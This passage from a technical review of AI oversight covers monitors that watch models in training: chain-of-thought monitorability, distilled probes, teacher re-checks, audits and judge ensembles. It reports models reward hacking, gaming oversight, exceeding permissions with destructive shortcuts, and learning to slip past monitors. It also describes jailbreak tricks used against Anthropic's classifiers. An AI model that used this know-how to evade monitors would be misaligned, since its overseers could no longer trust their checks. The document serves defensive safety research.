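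The decline also makes OpenAI's favourable results for Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have missed more misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports on oversight gaming, in which a model acts on its thoughts about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines a test. OpenAI measures this only when the model writes those thoughts down, so a model that writes down fewer of them would appear to game oversight less.

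OpenAI's overview doesn't give a cause for the decline. Korbak attributed it to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture changes or direct optimization pressure on the chain of thought. His team had found that control over the reasoning rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. Across a few generations of models, this control also correlated strongly with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. But the correlation doesn't establish a cause, since several things changed between generations.

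One of those changes was recurrent depth, which lets a model process the same text several times before it writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Mowshowitz doubts that greater capability explains the whole decline, because the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested. He says accidental pressure on the reasoning and changes in the training data are other possible causes. Training otherwise identical models with and without each change could help separate these explanations.

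### Whether to train on what monitors find

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason for never rewarding or penalizing a model's reasoning, arguing that unsupervised reasoning may contain things that training penalizes in outputs, including an intention to misbehave. Redwood Research extends the argument to observed reward hacks, since penalizing them may only hide the tendency and give the developer a misleading picture of the model. A developer who withholds these penalties accepts that the monitor will find some misbehaviour that training never directly penalizes.

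Anthropic doesn't train directly on the verdicts of its monitors or alignment audits, but it does act on their findings. When a monitor detects a problem, the company builds a fixed test that reproduces it and uses the test to develop a remedy. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source, and the original monitor isn't used in the process. This resembles the ordinary machine learning practice of using separate data for training, tuning and final testing. Repeated use of the monitor's findings still creates some selection pressure.

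After early internal users of Mythos Preview saw the model exceed its permissions and take destructive shortcuts, Anthropic added training environments that penalized such actions but gave no reward for completing the task. If completing the task had been rewarded, a policy could have earned the most by taking a forbidden shortcut covertly. The design removes that one incentive for evasion, but only in those environments.

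Some experiments support limited use of monitors in training. The policy that Baker and colleagues penalized cheated less overall, at least for a time, although the monitor could not detect the cheating that remained. Wong and colleagues reduced reward hacking with better-designed penalties and screening, and Prasad and colleagues used distilled probes as a reward without seeing signs of evasion. A developer who rejects all such methods may end up with a policy that misbehaves more. OpenAI's stated position leaves some room for them, since Guan and colleagues write that the company aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on chains of thought. The company's system card for Astra mentions research into training that encourages monitorability without rewarding obfuscation.

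The disagreement is partly about how a developer would notice a mistake. For a frontier model, the monitor may be the main source of information about cheating, so training on it can make that information less reliable and make it harder to judge whether the training worked.

Hiding the reasoning from graders may also not be enough. Pachocki points out that models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Redwood Research warns against focusing too much on direct training on the chain of thought, because penalties on outputs can spill over into the reasoning and new models can learn bad habits from the transcripts of older ones. Either effect could matter more than the small leak that OpenAI found.

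## Trials of teacher re-checks and ensembles

A distilled monitor takes so little compute to run that a developer can add other checks, such as sending some cases back to the teacher or combining the student's score with those of other monitors. Researchers have tried both, though rarely with a distilled misbehaviour monitor and a policy trained against it.

### Which cases reach the teacher

In a teacher re-check, the student scores every case, and a routing rule determines which cases the teacher also judges. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) gives such a rule for probes that detect harmful prompts. Let $p$ be the probability the student assigns to misbehaviour and $\tau$ a margin between 0 and 0.5. The monitor passes the case if $p$ is at most $\tau$, flags it if $p$ is at least $1-\tau$, and otherwise sends it to a check that uses more compute. With a margin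 of 0.1, it passes a case that scores 0.04, flags one that scores 0.97, and sends one that scores 0.5 to the second check.

In their system, the check that takes more compute is a set of extra terms that multiply activations together within the same classifier. The cascade performed about as well as computing every term for every prompt, and on average used only slightly more parameters than a linear probe. The same rule works with a teacher as the later stage.

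The rule relies on the student's mistakes lying near its decision boundary, as they often do on ordinary data. In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write a text by revising all of it over many steps. They counted the steps at which a probe's score was close to the boundary. The probe's F1 fell steadily as this count rose, and was about 30 points lower at the highest count than at the lowest.

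The average cost per case is

$$C=c_S+(e+a)\,c_T$$

where $c_S$ and $c_T$ are the costs of one student verdict and one teacher verdict, $e$ is the share of cases the rule escalates, and $a$ is the share the developer audits at random. (A few cases fall into both groups, so the formula slightly overstates the cost.)

Figures from Cunningham and colleagues fit this formula. In an earlier cascade at Anthropic, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the more accurate second one and passed about 10% of traffic to it. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per case, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of that, as they report. They then replaced the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, which cut the average to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.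 When the student uses so little compute, the second classifier accounts for nearly all of the total, so using it to audit 1% of cases would add 18%, compared with 2% in the older cascade.

### Cases the student passes with confidence

If the student gives a cheat a score of 0.04, the cheat never reaches the teacher. If the rule escalates 90% of cheats and the teacher recognizes 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. If the policy then shifts towards cheats that reach the teacher only 20% of the time, the cascade catches 19%, and even a perfect teacher would catch only 20%.

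If the reward depends on the cascade's verdict, training pushes the policy toward cheating that the student doesn't escalate to the teacher. As fewer cases escalate, the developer's costs and the number of flags both fall, just as they would if the policy had stopped cheating.

Random audits cover confident misses because they ignore the student's score, but they work slowly. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is a confident miss and the developer audits 1% of outputs. The chance that a given output is a miss and also lands in the audit is 1 in 100,000. After $N$ outputs, the chance that the audit has included at least one miss is

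$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{N}$$

which reaches 95% at about 300,000 outputs. The audit needs only about 3,000 teacher verdicts by then. At the price Chang and colleagues paid for GPT-5's judgements, these would cost about $6, though long transcripts from a coding agent would cost much more. The delay matters more than the money. The policy has by then produced about 300 of these misses and, if the verdicts feed the reward, has earned full reward for nearly all of them.

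The calculation also assumes that the teacher recognizes every miss it sees. If it recognizes 80%, the developer needs about 375,000 outputs.

At a 1% audit rate, the student monitor makes about 300 misses before the audits have a 95% chance of catching one, however common misses are. If training raises the share of outputs that are misses from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5, the number of outputs needed to reach that chance falls from about 300,000 to about 1,500. Audits are therefore good at revealing that a policy has learned to exploit the student's misses, but they are poor at finding the rare outputs from which that learning starts.

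Audits also let a developer estimate recall under the current policy. Suppose the policy writes a million outputs, and the teacher confirms 4,800 cheats among the escalated ones. A 1% audit of the outputs the student passed finds 12 more. Each audited output represents 100, so the student passed about 1,200 cheats, and the cascade's recall is about 80%. Because the audit found only 12 cheats, the estimate is imprecise, and the results are compatible with roughly 620 to 2,100 missed cheats, or a recall between 70% and 89%. The estimate also leaves out any cheat the teacher would clear, because the teacher supplies the labels.

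### Retraining the student and rewarding the policy

The developer can use the teacher's verdicts to retrain the student, since the original training data may contain few examples of what the policy writes now. The developer samples outputs from the current policy, has the teacher label them, adds them to the old data and trains the student again, repeating this as the policy changes.

The teacher has already labeled the escalated cases, but they all come from the region where the student's confidence was low, so a student retrained only on them gets no examples of its confident misses. The audit supplies some, though in the example above 10,000 audited outputs contain only 12. A deliberate search can find more. Bukharin and colleagues needed only about 1,000 discovered failures to make their reward models much harder to exploit.

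Retraining the student on the teacher's labels can't remove the teacher's errors and may entrench them. If the teacher misses a cheat, the cheat enters the training data labelled as good behaviour. As the policy produces more such cheats, more of the training data teaches the student to pass them. The developer should also keep cheats the student once missed as a permanent test, since a student retrained on new cheats may stop detecting earlier ones.

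When a teacher's re-check affects the reward, the policy is trained against the teacher too. The reward then depends on the student, the routing rule and the teacher together, and a cheat that reaches the teacher and convinces it keeps its full reward. Policies have learned to convince a teacher, gpt-oss-120b, with invented rules even when only its students supplied the reward. Adding the teacher's verdicts to the reward would select for such outputs directly.

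Audits are also a weak deterrent unless the penalties are very large. With the invented rewards from the coding example, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average and an undetected cheat earns 1. If the student always passes a certain cheat and the only risk is an audit with probability $a$ and penalty $P$, honesty pays better when

$$1-aP<0.4$$

At an audit rate of 1%, the penalty has to exceed 60 points. A penalty this large and rare would probably make training erratic, because a whole update could depend on whether the audit included one particular output. If the developer keeps the audit out of the reward, the audit no longer deters the policy, but its verdicts remain a cleaner measure of how the policy behaves.

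A re-check by a reasoning model can also fail because the model runs out of tokens before it answers. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested reasoning models as monitors with a limit on the number of tokens they could produce. When the hidden reasoning used up the limit, the model returned nothing, and the software recorded a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. On simple harmless inputs, o3 needed 46 tokens to return a valid score half the time, compared with 117 on harmful inputs with adversarial text attached. The adversarial inputs were also longer, which may explain some of the difference. A developer who treats an empty reply as a pass could therefore lose the re-check on adversarial inputs, where it is most needed.

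### A distilled probe in production

Cunningham and colleagues tested a cascade, whose first stage was distilled, on real Claude traffic and against paid attackers. The cascade looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give information it should withhold, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's older system used one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. Attackers got past it by scattering a request across the functions of a computer program, or by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. An "exchange classifier", which reads each output together with its prompt, made these tricks harder but used 50% more compute. The researchers then put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it, and finally replaced the added classifier with a probe.

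In the table, an attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Cost relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
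| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the experiments behind the final design, the probe read the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. It learned from the soft labels of a much larger classifier, which the researchers had built from the same model. Hard labels from the original training data worked about as well. The probe's great advantage is that it needs little compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

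In production, the probe watches every conversation as Claude writes. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a score before conversion to a probability. The later stage is a different model from the probe's teacher, so it could in principle catch some of the teacher's errors too.

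The two scores complement each other. On about 7,000 saved jailbreak exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through than the pair of classifiers, which takes more compute. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the same exchanges they used to measure success, which somewhat inflates the result, although equal weights did nearly as well.

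For a month, the final system scored production traffic in the background. It escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and would have refused 0.05%, using about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

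One vulnerability is too few to establish how much safer the system is. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and payments also changed between some of the trials. Expert attackers outside the paid programme did find attacks on the cascade of two classifiers that worked on all the questions, though they needed much effort and automated tools. There is stronger evidence that the probe cut costs without an obvious loss of protection.

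The adversaries in these trials were all users, not the policy. A user can change only the prompt, but Wong and colleagues found that a policy in training can also shift the activations that the probe reads. The routing rule would also matter more against a policy, because the probe alone decides about 94.5% of exchanges. If a policy learned to keep its probe score low, its exchanges would never reach the classifier. However, human attackers can study a defence and plan around it, which an ordinary training update can't do.

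### Combining the scores of several monitors

An ensemble combines the scores of several monitors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ that $k$ reward models give to one answer:

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i$ |
| Minimum | $\min_i R_i$ |
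| Variance-penalized | $\bar R-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2$ |

Suppose five models all give an honest answer 1.3 points. For a flawed answer, one model gives 3 points and the other four give 1. The flawed answer's mean is 1.4, so it wins if scores are averaged. Its minimum is 1, and its variance-penalized score with $\lambda=0.5$ is 1.08, so the honest answer wins under either of these rules. But if all five models give the flawed answer 3 points, it scores 3 under every rule.

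For monitors that return a flag or a pass, the counterpart of the minimum is to flag whatever any member flags. The ensemble then misses a cheat only if all its members do. If two monitors each miss a share $m$ of cheats and their misses have correlation $\rho$, they jointly miss

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

When $m$ is 10%, two independent monitors both miss 1% of cheats. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5%. When one misses a cheat, the other then misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%.

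The same numbers determine how far a policy has to move to evade the monitors. A policy that cheats on every attempt needs 2.3 nats of KL divergence to produce only cheats that a single monitor misses. A second monitor raises this to 4.6 nats if its errors are independent of the first's, but only to 2.9 if their misses correlate at 0.5. The second monitor also adds false alarms. If each flags 5% of honest attempts, the pair may flag up to 10%, and raising the thresholds to prevent this loses some of the added recall.

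### How ensembles held up under optimization

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five students on the judgements of one teacher, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The students had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, depending on the experiment. Students in the same ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the scoring layer. In half of the conditions, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

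With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 draws, the 44-million-parameter ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than single students, or about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. The gold score fell under the mean rule when the labels were noisy, but never under the minimum or variance-penalized rules.

The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. The minimum and variance-penalized rules slowed the fall in the gold score but prevented it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single student needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The gains persisted when the students were almost as large as the policy.

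These results are encouraging for errors in which a student's output differs from its teacher's. Students trained with different seeds make partly different errors of this kind, and a cautious rule for combining their outputs cancels many of them. Like the original design, however, the experiment could not reveal the teacher's own errors.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgements instead and reached a more cautious conclusion. They trained a language model from scratch (pretraining) five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and turned each copy into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members all came from one pretrained copy with ensembles whose members each came from a different copy.

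The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but optimization revealed differences between them. Two models with different pretraining usually ranked different summaries first out of 16. Models with the same pretraining gave higher scores to each other's top-ranked summaries, which suggests that they shared errors. In a summarization test with the largest reward models, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model beat the original policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining raised it to 90%.

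Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately still failed to prevent several kinds of reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about 50% of its answers ended up as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that can be wrong. Every member of the ensemble favoured these changes, so neither the minimum nor the variance of their scores could reveal them. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the decision boundary but often badly far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

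In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) retested the three rules with four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. They also tried building varied components inside one reward model and merging them into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. The merged models generally reached higher gold scores than the ensembles, though their scores also declined somewhat after peaking. The gold model was trained on the same human preference data as the models it evaluated, so its scores may not have revealed errors that those models shared.

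Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, studied an ensemble of models from different developers. The policy, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved school arithmetic problems. An evaluator model read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability of answering "Yes". When the policy evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the true answers. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times.

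The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging logarithms is already fairly cautious, because one firm rejection sharply lowers the average. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the combined reward is the same as if all four had given it about 31%. The collapse therefore suggests that the policy found text that most or all of the evaluators accepted, and the researchers' reading of the outputs supports this.

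Showing the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. In another version of the experiment, the researchers gave a single evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the problems, and accuracy stayed stable. With correct answers on only 1% of problems, accuracy declined slightly. The policy couldn't tell which problems these were, so the setup resembles a random audit whose results feed into the reward.

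That seems to contradict the calculation that a 1% audit needs an enormous penalty. One possible explanation is that the reward is a logarithm, which has no lower limit. If the evaluator is shown the right answer and gives "Yes" a probability of one in a million, the reward is −13.8, compared with nearly 0 for a solution it accepts. The audit also differed from a teacher re-check because it used true answers. A teacher that accepted the same empty assurances would not have corrected anything.

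### Why students of one teacher fail together

Distillation gives students a common source of error. Suppose a teacher misses 5% of cheats and all its students copy those misses. Each student also misses 5.3% of the cheats that the teacher catches, independently of the other students, so its total miss rate is about 10%. If an ensemble flags whatever any member flags, then $k$ students jointly miss

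$$5\%+95\%\times(5.3\%)^k$$

An ensemble of two students misses 5.3% of cheats, and an ensemble of five misses 5.0%. The correlation between two students' misses is about 0.47, although the mistakes they don't inherit from the teacher are independent. Adding students can close the gap between student and teacher, but the ensemble never catches more cheats than sending every case to the teacher would.

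Real students copy their teachers less exactly. The judge that Chang and colleagues distilled avoided some of GPT-5's errors. Several such students might disagree on some of the teacher's errors, which would help reveal them. But students of one teacher often share an architecture, pretraining and training data, so their own mistakes also correlate.

Using different teachers or unrelated judges helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture,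 and also between more accurate models, even from unrelated companies. When one model judged others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

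where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine amounted to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would amount to only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right. The majority vote did no better than the best single judge, apart from a negligible difference on one dataset. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the judges' errors were correlated. The answers counted as correct were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed about these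 items, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had model judges pick the better of two answers. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, amounted to about 3.5 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This suggests that ensembles that differ only by seed provide less independent evidence than ensembles of different models.

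Stronger judges made more correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors correlated at just 0.07 between frontier judges and small open judges, so mixing the two groups gave the most independent evidence. But the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, and on that benchmark a majority vote of the mixed panel was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than a majority vote of the three frontier judges (93.3%).

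Some published correlations between models' errors need careful interpretation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. When something unlikely happens, even forecasters who reasoned independently therefore err in the same direction. Correlations from judging tasks are a better guide to monitors, although none of these studies looked at a policy trained against the judges.

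A correlation from ordinary test data can also understate the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that if errors become concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup of judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority's decisions become less reliable. A policy that learned to fool three of five monitors might cause this. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes and to choose the voting rule before applying it to new data.

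### Disagreement alarms and held-out monitors

A developer can also use an ensemble to flag disagreements between two monitors instead of combining their scores. The flagged cases go to the teacher or a person. This can catch some confident misses that the routing rule doesn't catch, because it doesn't require the student to be unsure.

Leong tested such an alarm with attacks built to fool one classifier. Llama Guard, an independent classifier, flagged 37 (75.5%) of 49 inputs that the targeted classifier wrongly scored as safe. The best alternative flagged 93.9%. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, flagged 83.7% of 49 adversarial prompts and only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones.

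The alarm was weaker against an attacker that accounted for both classifiers. In one test, an attacker with full access to two closely related models got both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. These are small samples from a single-author study. The attacker also used gradients, which show how each change to an input would alter the score, and a policy in training doesn't have these gradients. But if the developer adds a penalty for disagreement to the reward, the policy does receive feedback on both monitors.

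In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the reward models ranked the policy's outputs less and less alike during reinforcement learning, especially if they had been pretrained separately. A developer could have used this growing disagreement as an alarm without gold scores. But the alarm would not have gone off for the longer summaries and the lists, because the reward models agreed on those.

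An alarm that tracks only the student's scores uses fewer resources. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. The alarm detected 86.8% of artificial changes in the input, and with the 100-score window it took about 40 further inputs on average. It shows that the scores have changed, but not whether the student has become less accurate, so a sensible response is to audit more outputs for a while.

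The value of a held-out monitor depends on how much its errors differ from the student's. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained policies with a larger reward model trained on the same human judgements, and with a prompted PaLM 2, which had not been trained on them. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more reward hacking. A bigger student of the same teacher would likewise be a poor held-out monitor.

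*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives another reason to use varied monitors. It measures the similarity of two models by the overlap in their mistakes and finds that LLM judges favour models similar to themselves. A held-out monitor should therefore differ from the policy as well as from the student. Even a monitor kept out of the reward can be misled, since the policy that learned to evade one judge in Wong and colleagues' experiments also misled three that were not used in the reward.

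The most useful held-out check may be one that uses a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's probe and classifier complemented each other better than two classifiers did, even though the probe and classifier were trained on the same kind of data. For a coding agent, the developer could rerun the original tests in a copy of the project that the policy never had access to. A persuasive comment would not affect the results, but the rerun would check only the behaviour that the tests measure.
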